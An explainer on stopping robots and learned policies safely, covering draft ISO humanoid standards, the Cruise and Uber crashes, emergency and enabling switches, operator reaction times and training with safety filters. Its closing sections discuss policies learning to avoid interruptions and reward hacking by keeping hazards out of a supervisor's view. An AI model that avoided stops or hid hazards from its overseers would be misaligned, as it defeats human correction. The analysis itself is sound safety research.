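No published ISO standard yet deals with these problems in factories. BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, which sets out the original proposal for one, explains the gap. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 covers service robots but not industrial workplaces.

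The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. In mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, meaning that experts in the responsible committee were reviewing it before a wider round of comments and votes. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that the project received approval in May 2025 and has a 36-month schedule, with publication planned for around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. A European version is also in preparation, with a starting date of 9 January 2026 according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

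The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover homes, shops or hospitals. It also leaves out flying robots, road vehicles, and robots whose speed and direction a human operator controls entirely. Part 1 covers the robot alone. Part 2 will cover complete installations, so questions such as how much floor to keep clear would belong there.

It is less clear how much Part 1 will specify about how a robot should stop. Novanta, a supplier that belongs to the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. This is sensible while the technology is changing so fast, but manufacturers and inspectors may then disagree about whether a damped collapse counts as safe. Synapticon says it is proposing its fall zone for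 the standard, but the committee may not accept it.

A new edition of a related standard, ISO 13482, has reached the final draft stage, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry published a draft plan in August 2026 for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including some on safety governance, and invited comments until 23 September. In June 2026, China also launched a programme to build the capacity to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 units, with targets for the end of the year. Many robots could therefore be at work well before ISO 25785-1 appears.

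### The Cruise accident

Unlike a humanoid, a car can stand still without balancing. But on the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco stopped after a collision and then made the outcome much worse by moving again.

A human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of the taxi, which belonged to the company Cruise. Cruise (2024) later published its investigation, including a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The main events were:

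| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| 3.8 | The traction control reacts because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest about 20 feet (6 m) further on |

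The car's response to a collision depended on where its software located the impact. It should have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact like this one, but could pull over to the outermost lane to get out of traffic after a side impact. The pedestrian was so close to the car that its lidar sensors detected little more than one raised leg. The software therefore located her beside the car instead of in front of it, and selected the pull-over response.

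A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map put the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software kept looking for a better position. If either the map or the impact location had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

Exponent found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed to the incident. The pull-over maneuver worked as designed but was based on an incorrect interpretation of the scene, so a low rate of component failures would not have prevented the incident.

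Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, criticises the idea behind the manoeuvre. Its goal, which the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", is only a stable, stopped state that should reduce the risk of a crash. Nothing guarantees that the risk is minimal, or that the car can reach that state safely. He argues that a car shouldn't move after a collision until it has established where all nearby pedestrians are, including any underneath it. He also advises reading the published investigation with some caution, since Cruise was trying to regain regulators' trust at the time.

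There was a case for pulling over. Stranded robotaxis had repeatedly blocked streets in San Francisco, and a stationary car can cause another crash. Let *p* be the chance that somebody is trapped and *H* the harm from driving on in that case. Let *q* be the chance that another vehicle hits the stationary car while it waits, and *h* the harm from that crash. Moving is the better choice only if

pH < qh

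On a motorway *q* may be high, but over a few seconds on a city street with a 25 mph limit it is small. Just after the car has hit something that could be a person, *p* is clearly not negligible. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. If it had waited briefly, they could have kept it still.

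A simple comparison of wheel speeds, which required no understanding of the scene, ended the dragging. This check was slow, triggering only after the car had been moving for four seconds, and the car took another three to stop. Even so, Koopman notes that without it the car might have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet (30 m). Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles.

Designers of humanoid robots face a harder version of the same choice. A robot that kneels when someone comes close could trap a child behind its legs, where its cameras may not see. One that tries to fall away from people could fall onto someone it has not detected. A standing humanoid can also wait for help only as long as its balance controller and battery keep working, whereas the taxi could have waited with its brakes on.

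## Stops triggered by people

Like Cruise's remote staff, anyone who has to stop a robot by hand may act too late. The robot keeps moving while they notice the danger, decide to act and reach a control.

### The emergency stop button

An emergency stop button latches, meaning it stays down after someone presses it. ISO requires that a single action trigger the stop, that it work in every operating mode, and that it override everything else the machine is doing. The button is for unplanned events, such as a sleeve caught in the gripper.

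The standard also says that nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing the stop button. This is easy to satisfy for an arm on a table, but a humanoid's designers have to decide in advance whether the button makes the robot kneel or cuts its power, because the person pressing it has no time to choose.

A stop button can be out of reach or belong to a different machine. In the first edition of the standard, ISO (1996) warned about hand-held control panels, known as teach pendants, that people can unplug. The red button on an unplugged pendant looks the same but does nothing. A collar that prevents accidental presses can also make the button harder to press in a hurry. European Commission guidance rejects full collars in principle, unless tests show that a particular one is suitable.

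ISO 13850 classifies the emergency stop as a complementary measure that must not replace guards, scanners or other safety functions. The main reason, given by the sensor maker Leuze, is that a person has to trigger the stop. A button helps only if somebody sees the danger and has a free hand, whereas a scanner reacts to anyone who enters its field, including someone with their back to the robot.

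Releasing the emergency stop button must not restart the robot. Suppose a worker presses the button because a colleague is trapped behind the arm, and a third person later finds it down and releases it. If that restarted the robot, the arm could crush the colleague. The release therefore only permits a restart, which needs a separate command. This does not fully protect people when several are inside the danger zone, and the switch maker IDEC recommends extra precautions against an unintended reset in that case. With a learned policy, the software should also discard any action chunk left over from before the stop, since the policy based it on images that are now out of date.

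### The enabling switch

Programmers sometimes have to work next to an arm, inside the area that the scanner or gate normally protects. On ABB's robots, one of the inputs for these devices works only in automatic mode, according to ABB's *Safety manual for robot* (2020), while the emergency stop also works in manual mode.

A three-position enabling switch protects the programmer during this work. The robot can move only while the programmer holds the switch in its middle position. Universal Robots explains that a frightened person may either let go or clench their hand, and both actions stop the robot. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 makes the switch mandatory. Arms with force limiting could previously omit it.

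The switch saves the time it takes to reach for a button, but it still depends on the programmer noticing the danger. It doesn't protect a second person in the cell who isn't holding one. Someone tired of holding it could also wedge it in the middle position, so that letting go would no longer stop the robot.

### Wireless and remote stops

A mobile robot can't trail a cable to a stop button, so it uses a wireless one. The button sends the robot a short message many times a second to confirm that all is well. The robot stops if someone presses the button or if the messages cease, as they do when the button's battery runs out or the robot drives out of range.

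Designers have to choose how many consecutive messages the robot can miss before it stops. Suppose the transmitter sends 20 messages a second and interference destroys 10% of them at random. If the robot stops after four consecutive losses, or about 0.2 seconds, it will stop falsely roughly every nine minutes. If it waits for eight, false stops occur about once in two months, but a robot moving at 1 m/s travels another 20 cm before it reacts to a real loss of signal. Interference usually comes in bursts, so waiting longer would prevent fewer false stops in practice. When false stops are frequent, people are tempted to lengthen the delay too far. A humanoid should respond to a lost signal by standing still or kneeling.

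A remote operator can stop a robot that misjudges a situation when nobody is nearby to intervene. This fails if the connection drops, the cameras don't show the hazard or the operator is looking at something else. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* reports that Tesla's staff are also allowed to drive a robotaxi directly, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

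### One second, one metre

Assuming a person needs about one second to notice a dangerous movement and press a button, the tip of an arm moving at 1 m/s travels about a metre before the stop circuit receives the signal.

*A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) cites an experiment in which people pressed a button to raise a robot arm, but the arm moved towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press stop, and the time two standard deviations above the average was 1.42 seconds.

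The table applies these times to the arm from the section on the stop circuit. The arm needs 0.04 seconds for its logic and drives, and then 15 cm to brake from 1 m/s. For the remote operator, the table adds a network delay of 0.25 seconds. The robotaxi company Waymo gave this approximate figure for its staff abroad in a letter reported by The Verge.

| What triggers the stop | Delay before the signal arrives | Total distance travelled |
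|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner | 0.06 s | 0.25 m |
| Person nearby, average time | 0.53 s | 0.72 m |
| Person nearby, working figure | 1.00 s | 1.19 m |
| Person nearby, slow | 1.42 s | 1.61 m |
| Remote operator, working figure plus network | 1.25 s | 1.44 m |

If the 250 milliseconds cover only one direction, the remote operator's total rises to 1.69 m, because the image and the returning command are each delayed by that much. Either way, the person accounts for most of the delay.

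Better buttons can make a person's stop only slightly faster. In *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, Collins (1989) had twelve men watch a robot and press a stop button when the robot moved erratically. Their hands took only 0.11 to 0.17 seconds to reach the button, depending on its size and position. A large button on the front of the pendant was fastest, but it saved at most 0.06 seconds.

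Slowing the robot is a more effective remedy. When a person is slow to press stop, an arm moving at 14 cm/s travels 20 cm first, and one moving at 25 cm/s travels 36 cm. A programmer's face may be only 20 to 30 cm from the arm, so Helander and colleagues considered the usual limit of 25 cm/s for such work arbitrary.

In one test, nine men who knew that a robot arm would sometimes overshoot its target reacted to the overshoot in 0.25 to 0.4 seconds. They reacted more quickly when the arm moved faster, probably because the overshoot was easier to see. These times are a poor guide to ordinary work, where someone may watch a robot for months without needing to stop it.

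### When the danger is rare

Reaction times also leave out people who never press the button. Helander and colleagues model the decision with signal detection theory, which treats a dangerous movement as a signal that the observer has to distinguish from safe ones. In simplified form, the observer should press if the movement is at least β times as likely to be seen when there is danger as when there is none:

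β = (1 − p)/p × c/m

Here *p* is the share of movements that are dangerous, *c* is the loss from a false stop, and *m* is the loss from missing a danger. If one movement in 10,000 is dangerous and a miss causes 1,000 times as much loss as a false stop, β is about 10. If dangerous movements become ten times rarer, β rises to about 100.

As the policy improves, even a perfectly rational observer should wait for stronger evidence before stopping the robot, which delays the stop. Real observers also feel pressure to keep a production line moving, which may make them stop the robot too rarely, and they may not be watching, although the model assumes they are.

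### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 driving under Uber's experimental software, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

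| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the pedestrian and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
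| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The software lost more than four seconds because it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it couldn't predict her path. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

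Uber built in the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard, and it relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. But the software didn't alert her when the delay began. If, after that second, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, it would not brake hard even to reduce the impact.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved the pedestrian. The car was about 22 m away when the software recognised the emergency, so stopping in time required a deceleration of roughly 8.4 m/s². The car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, but Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and limited how quickly the deceleration could increase. Under those limits, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at more than 30 mph even if it had braked immediately.

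The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. The agency named her distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor oversight and weak precautions against automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that rarely fails. Uber's test cars had covered that route about 50,000 times. In less than a year, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, so it had good reason to expect distraction.

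### The layer that was switched off

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, with a camera and radar that didn't rely on Uber's software. Both systems switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

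Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding her in 17 cases and hitting her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran these simulations itself and assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the top of the system's stated speed range for pedestrians. However, in an independent track test, a car of the same model also either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

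The technical obstacles were temporary. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on priorities for the brakes, and the factory system stayed on.

An independent safety layer protects a robot only in the modes in which it is active. Uber's software and the operator were both supposed to prevent a collision, but the software's emergency design assumed that the operator would act. Uber had also removed the second person from its test cars about five months before the crash. Volvo's braking was off, so the last real protection was one person's attention.

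Designers who combine a learned policy with a machine's existing safety system should let either one stop the machine. This will cause some false stops, which can be dangerous in traffic. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although this doesn't show that unnecessary braking caused the collisions. The better response to false stops is to make the existing safety system more accurate, or to drive more slowly while testing it, as Uber did afterwards.

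### Hazards no sensor was built for

A reasonable argument for letting people trigger stops is that they can recognise hazards no engineer anticipated. Koopman, quoted in The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI*, expects people to keep a safety role for the foreseeable future because no AI system can predict everything that might happen on the road. The Tempe crash partly supports him, since Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing mid-block, while the company's operators met them routinely and had trained for them.

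There is good reason to give people a stop button, but they may not press it in time. Experiments may also overestimate how well people do this. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, a 2026 driving-simulator study, the automation failed in every automated trial, and the researchers had told participants that it might. Few people supervising a reliable robot will be as alert as those participants.

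Supervising several robots makes the problem worse. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), remote operators helped automated vehicles past road works. They left requests unattended longest when they had four to handle and shortest when they had one. Operators also differed most from one another when they had four. The extra requests interfered less with choosing a path for the vehicle than with specifying its trajectory in detail. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies for the US defence research agency DARPA in which one person supervised 100 robots, but the measured workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold.

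*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) found that vibration or other touch signals, with or without visual cues, made people more aware of hazards than visual cues alone and did not add to their workload. But these signals work only if a system has already detected the hazard.

Commercial fleets already have far more vehicles than staff. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) reports that the Chinese company WeRide had 40 vehicles per operator, up from 10 a year earlier, and that its rival Pony AI had 20. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide still had three vehicles per operator.

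These agents mainly answer cars that ask for help, so they can't be expected to catch a hazard the car has failed to recognise. If one agent instead watched 43 cars in turn for two seconds each, a hazard visible for four seconds would have about a 7% chance of appearing on the screen.

It is hard to judge how busy the agents are. None of the seven companies that answered US senator Ed Markey's questions about their remote staff disclosed how often those staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If each car asked for help once an hour and each request took 20 seconds, Waymo's agents would be busy about a quarter of the time, and a car would rarely have to wait. But if a city-wide power cut made all 3,000 cars ask at once, the last ones would wait about 14 minutes, so each car must be able to stay safe on its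 own for at least that long.

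## What overrides do to the policy they supervise

After a supervisor prevents a collision, the policy has to finish the task from wherever the override left the robot. If training includes overrides, the policy may also learn to rely on the corrections or to avoid situations in which people stop the robot.

### Pushed off the demonstrated path

On the Franka arm, the safety filter cut the π0.5 policy's success on the sponge task from 6 runs in 20 to 1. Huang and colleagues blame distribution shift. The demonstrations followed the direct route to the goal, but the filter pushed the gripper to places they had not covered, where the policy's actions became unreliable. The robot usually failed early. If the task's four stages count equally, it completed about half of one stage on average.

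Huang and colleagues kept the filter and still trained each policy on 200 demonstrations per task, but 150 of these now showed other routes. In the "varied" set, the demonstrator followed curved or sideways-shifted paths with no obstacle present. In the "avoidance" set, an obstacle blocked the direct path and the demonstrator went over it or around either side. The table shows the share of runs in which the robot completed its task. The robot hit the obstacle in every run without the filter and in no run with it.

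| Policy and task | No filter, direct routes | Filter, direct routes | Filter, varied routes | Filter, avoidance routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The harm from the filter depended on both the model and the task. GR00T's success did not fall on the sponge task, but it fell from 14 of 20 runs to 8 on the drawer task. Twenty runs are too few to be sure that drop is real. The benefit of other routes is much clearer for π0.5, which went from 1 success to 13 or more on both tasks. The difference between the varied and avoidance sets could easily be chance.

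The varied set is more useful in practice because the demonstrator doesn't need to know what obstacles the robot will meet. Adding only 50 demonstrations instead of 150 still raised π0.5's success on the sponge task to 50% with varied routes and 60% with avoidance routes. The benefit also carried over between tasks. When π0.5 learned from 100 avoidance demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 direct demonstrations of the drawer task, it closed the drawer in 65% of filtered runs, compared with 5% after direct demonstrations alone.

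Huang and colleagues support the approach with a short proof. Let p₀ describe how often each state occurs in the direct demonstrations, p_ν how often it occurs in the new ones, and p_S how often the robot visits it while the filter is on. The distance TV between two such distributions adds up their differences over all states, so it is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they have no states in common. If a share β of the demonstrations is new, the distance between the mixture and the filtered states is at most

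(1 − β) TV(p₀, p_S) + β TV(p_ν, p_S)

For example, if the direct demonstrations are at a distance of 1.6 from the filtered states and the new ones are at 1.0, a mixture with β = 0.75 is at most 1.15 away. The new demonstrations therefore help whenever they are closer to the filtered states than the direct ones are. However, the proof treats p_S as fixed, while a retrained policy moves differently and so reaches different states. Being closer to the filtered states also doesn't guarantee success, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof.

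π0.5 still needed the filter after training on the new demonstrations. Without the filter, it avoided the obstacle in 80% of runs after varied training and 65% after avoidance training. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%.

### Slowing down without leaving the path

Another way to keep the policy in familiar states is to change only the robot's speed, an approach Römer and colleagues call path-consistent safety filtering (PACS). Their software turns each action chunk into a smooth trajectory through the positions the policy chose. Up to 1,000 times a second, it checks whether the robot could continue briefly and then brake to a stop along the same path without endangering anyone. If the check fails, the robot follows the last stopping motion that passed. As in Black-Box Simplex, the robot therefore always has a verified stop available.

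Slowing a robot down could confuse a policy that has only seen movements at normal speed. The policies on the real arm received camera images and joint angles but no speeds, and a single image looks much the same whether the arm is moving quickly or slowly. A policy that receives joint speeds might react differently.

Römer and colleagues tested the method on a Franka arm next to a person. In the sorting task, the robot put red blocks into a box while the person took green blocks from the same table. The robot succeeded in 80% of 30 runs with path-consistent braking and 43% with a control barrier function. Recorded paths show that the barrier function did worse because it often pushed the arm outside the region covered by the demonstrations, and the policy had trouble bringing it back.

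The average success rate was 80% with braking and 79% without any filter across this task, two versions of a handover task, and a feeding task. The unfiltered robot broke a safety limit in every run and spent 56% of the time outside its limits. The feeding task shows how much slowing a policy can tolerate. The robot put a fork into the mouth of a printed face, and the impact energy could not exceed 0.001 joules. With an effective moving mass of 4 kg (an illustrative figure), that limits the speed to about 2 cm/s. The robot succeeded in 63% of runs both with and without the filter.

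These averages do not show how much task success fell in the simulations. Without any moving obstacle filter, a standard controller completed 91% of runs on three tasks. Converting the policy's actions into joint trajectories reduced this to 70%, even with the braking switched off, probably because of small inaccuracies in the conversion. With the braking on, success was 69% or 72%, depending on the safety rule. With the barrier filter, which used the same kind of conversion, success was only 4%.

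Path-consistent braking cannot get a robot past an obstacle that stays on its path. If someone leaves a bottle between the gripper and the sponge, the robot stops in front of it and stays there for as long as the policy keeps choosing the same path. Huang and colleagues placed such an obstacle in every run, so braking alone would have left the arm stuck. Römer and colleagues designed their method for obstacles that move and left stationary ones to future work.

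Combining the two approaches would make sense. The robot would brake for a passing hand and take a detour only if the obstacle was still there after a few seconds. The policy would then need demonstrations of detours, but the filter would push it off its path less often. The two studies share two authors, so tests by an unconnected group would also be valuable.

### Three ways to change an action during training

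A reinforcement learning policy can encounter the filter's corrections before deployment if the filter runs during training. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the filtering methods into replacement, projection and masking.

Suppose a robot is halfway between two walls and can move at up to 1.0 m/s in either direction, but the filter classifies only speeds up to 0.6 m/s as safe. The policy outputs 1.0 m/s to the right.

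- **Replacement** discards the proposal. The robot either does what a fallback controller commands, such as standing still, or moves at a random safe speed.
- **Projection** chooses the nearest safe action, 0.6 m/s to the right. The barrier filters described earlier work this way.
- **Masking** prevents the policy from choosing an unsafe action at all. With a list of actions, the software deletes the unsafe ones, as a shield does. With a continuous speed, it can shrink the whole range, so 1.0 becomes 0.6 and 0.5 becomes 0.3.

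The methods also affect exploration differently. Projection turns every excessive speed into exactly 0.6 m/s, so the robot tries the limit far more often than any lower speed. Random replacement spreads the attempts evenly over the safe range. Masking keeps the policy's pattern of exploration, but the simple version above works only if the safe range has the same centre as the full range. Next to a single wall, where the centres differ, this version would have to forbid some safe speeds.

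Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a drone that could move in only two dimensions. They used five learning algorithms and repeated each training run ten times. No method allowed a safety violation, whereas the unprotected policies still broke limits after training had settled. Replacement earned the most reward on average and needed the fewest interventions on the drone task.

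This result may not carry over to an arm among household objects. In both tests, the goal was to stay near one position, so a random safe action probably did little harm. A random substitute would set back an arm reaching for a mug much more. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection because it was harder to implement and small numerical errors sometimes left its optimisation without a solution. They accept that it may be the best choice for developers who already have a barrier or predictive filter.

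### Recording the proposed or the executed action

When the policy proposes 1.0 m/s and the robot moves at 0.6, the learner has to record one of these speeds with the resulting reward. Suppose the reward equals the speed:

| Record | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Proposed action with a penalty | 1.0 | 0.6 minus the penalty |
| Executed action | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Recording the executed action seems more accurate, because that action earned the reward, but whether the learner can use it depends on the algorithm. An off-policy algorithm can learn from actions that something else chose, whereas an on-policy algorithm assumes that its current policy chose every recorded action. If the policy would almost never have chosen the executed action, recording it misrepresents the policy's behaviour. The common algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is on-policy, so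 a learner that uses it should record the proposed action.

Recording only the proposed action hides how unsafe the proposal was. If the filter caps speed at 0.6 m/s, proposals of 0.7 and 1.0 m/s both become 0.6 and earn the same reward, so training does not push the policy toward the milder one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) calls this action aliasing. Its effect depends on how the developer connects the filter. If the filter is treated as part of the environment, a second network that predicts rewards learns the filter's effect indirectly. If the filter is instead the last layer of the policy, the learner calculates how a small change in the proposed speed would change the executed speed. Above 0.6 m/s that change is zero, so the calculation gives the policy no direction in which to improve.

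A penalty restores the missing information. In its squared form, the reward becomes

r − α‖a − u‖²

where *a* is the proposed action, *u* is the executed one and α sets the size of the penalty. With α = 1, a proposal of 1.0 earns 0.6 − 0.16 = 0.44, one of 0.7 earns 0.59, and one of 0.6 earns the full 0.6. The policy now learns to propose the speed that the robot will actually carry out.

Krasowski and colleagues got their highest rewards and lowest intervention rates when they used the penalty, with both replacement and projection. Recording the executed action helped with projection but harmed replacement, probably because a replacement is often further from anything the policy would have done. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more damage when the filter was the last layer of the policy, but that with suitable corrections, including a penalty, this arrangement could match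 or beat the alternative.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested training with a filter in simulation and on a small real drone. They filtered the actions during training, penalised the squared size of each correction and started every run from a state that the filter could keep safe. A drone trained without the filter followed its route poorly once the filter was on, and it could repeatedly push against a limit and bounce back, an effect called chattering. The drone trained with the filter flew more smoothly and followed its route better.

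### What the filter costs in the long run

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filter during training need not limit how good a policy can become, provided that the same filter stays on in use. Researchers have often assumed that it does. If the filter blocks only actions that would make a violation unavoidable, the best safe policy never proposes a blocked action, so the filter leaves it unchanged and training can still find it. Every filtered policy is also safe, so none can perform better than the best safe one.

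Real filters also block some safe actions, for example when the ellipsoid around an obstacle is too large. If the best route runs through the blocked space, the policy cannot learn to take it, however long it trains. The proof also covers only the performance a policy eventually reaches, not how long training takes.

*FAITH* (2026) applies the approach to more complex robots, including humanoids. PPO receives the action the policy proposed and the reward that followed the filtered action, and the task reward has no safety term. The policy can therefore adapt to interventions without trading task reward against safety. But *FAITH* also learns the filter, so the robot's safety depends on the filter's accuracy.

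Without a correction penalty, a policy may also come to depend on the filter, because it loses nothing by proposing dangerous actions. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues acknowledge this risk but don't consider it a problem as long as the filter stays on. But a supervisor can be turned off, as the emergency braking on Uber's test car was. Dependence also makes any flaw in the supervisor more dangerous, because the policy proposes more unsafe actions. The penalty should make such proposals rarer, which seems worth a small loss in task reward.

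Training a policy with one filter doesn't prepare it for every other filter. If engineers later widen the margin around people or replace braking with steering, the robot will reach states that its training didn't cover. They should therefore test the policy and the filter together after changing either one.

### Learning from people's corrections

A person can take over by remote control when a policy is about to fail, guide the robot through the difficulty and then hand control back. A recording of this correction shows what to do in a state the policy reached, so developers don't have to guess where it will go wrong. Huang and colleagues' varied demonstrations require that guesswork, but people can record them before the first version of the policy exists. Corrections require someone to watch an unfinished policy, and a retrained version may fail in new situations.

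If a policy learns by imitation, the developer should record the executed action, because the proposed one is the mistake. The developer should also discard the moments just before the takeover. If a person needs about a second to react and the robot takes 15 actions a second, roughly 15 bad actions precede each correction.

Corrections can easily have little effect on training because they make up so little of the data. A four-second correction in a ten-minute run supplies 60 of 9,000 actions, or 0.7%. If training gives every action equal weight, the policy mostly learns to imitate its previous version. Developers can give the corrections more weight, but too much could make the policy perform recovery movements when nothing is wrong.

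For reinforcement learning, a human takeover works like action replacement. The results of Krasowski and colleagues suggest caution about training an on-policy algorithm on the human's actions as if the policy had chosen them. Off-policy algorithms are better suited to such data, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that they can even treat the safety filter as an expert and learn from its actions. A person is usually a better teacher than a filter, because a filter that slows the robot in front of a box doesn't show it how to get around the box.

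Pressing a stop button teaches the policy even less. It marks a moment when something seemed wrong to a person, who may have been mistaken, and it doesn't show the policy a better action. If a developer treats every stop as a failure, the policy may learn to avoid whatever makes people nervous, whether or not it is dangerous.

### When a stop changes what the robot prefers

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how to interrupt a learning robot without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. Its example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or carry them in from outside. Outside work is more important and earns more reward, but it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in.

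Suppose sorting inside pays 1.0 and carrying a box in pays 1.5 (the original example uses 0.6 and 1). Going outside pays nothing by itself. When it rains, the stop forces the robot to stand still, which also pays nothing. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value Q(s, a) of taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move that estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

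Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor for later rewards, and s′ is the next state. Q-learning uses the best action available in that state, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes there.

If we ignore discounting, Q-learning assigns going outside a value of 1.5, because carrying a box is the best action there even if a person sometimes prevents it. Sarsa averages over what the robot actually does outside. It carries a box half the time and stands still the other half, so the value is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.75. Sorting is worth 1.0, so with Sarsa the robot stays inside. The interruptions have unintentionally discouraged it from working outside.

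Orseau and Armstrong call a policy safely interruptible if interruptions don't permanently distort what it learns. In the long run, it should choose the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa does not. Sarsa gains it with a small change to the update, which, when a person interrupts, uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one. With this change, the value of going outside returns to 1.5.

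Q-learning gives the right answer here only if the software records the stop as a forced action. If it instead records that the robot tried to carry a box and received no reward, the logged reward for carrying is 1.5 half the time and 0 otherwise. Q-learning then also values carrying at 0.75 and keeps the robot inside.

This conflicts with the earlier advice to record both the proposed action and the filtered result when training with a filter. What to record depends on whether the policy should take the override into account. A filter that will always be there is effectively part of the robot's world, and the policy performs better if it learns how the filter behaves. But if a person stops the robot because of rain, the policy shouldn't take that into account, because the stop isn't part of the task.

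A correction penalty directly discourages the policy from triggering its supervisor. Usually the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to act safely, but a policy that can influence the supervisor's sensors can also avoid it by keeping a hazard out of view. Krasowski and colleagues warn more generally that reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in a way nobody intended, could defeat their penalty. Developers can reduce this risk by calculating the penalty in simulation, where the true position of every object is available.

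### What the theorem assumes

The theorem for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states, with every state reachable from every other. Rewards must be bounded, the size of the updates must shrink at a suitable rate, and the robot must try every action in every state infinitely often. A robot with cameras never sees most possible images, and it estimates values with a neural network instead of the table the theorem assumes, which has one entry per state and action.

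The last requirement conflicts with stop circuits. If a stop always works in some state, the robot can never try the other actions there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the robot ignore some stops during learning. In one schedule that satisfies the theorem, the chance of ignoring a stop after *t* steps is c/ln(t), where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the robot still ignores 7% of stops after a million steps (about 18 hours at 15 actions a second) and 5% after a year. A smaller c reduces these figures but slows learning.

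An emergency stop has to work every time, even though the robot may then never learn what happens in the situations where it is stopped, such as carrying boxes in the rain. Engineers can also let the robot explore those situations in simulation, where ignoring a stop harms nobody.

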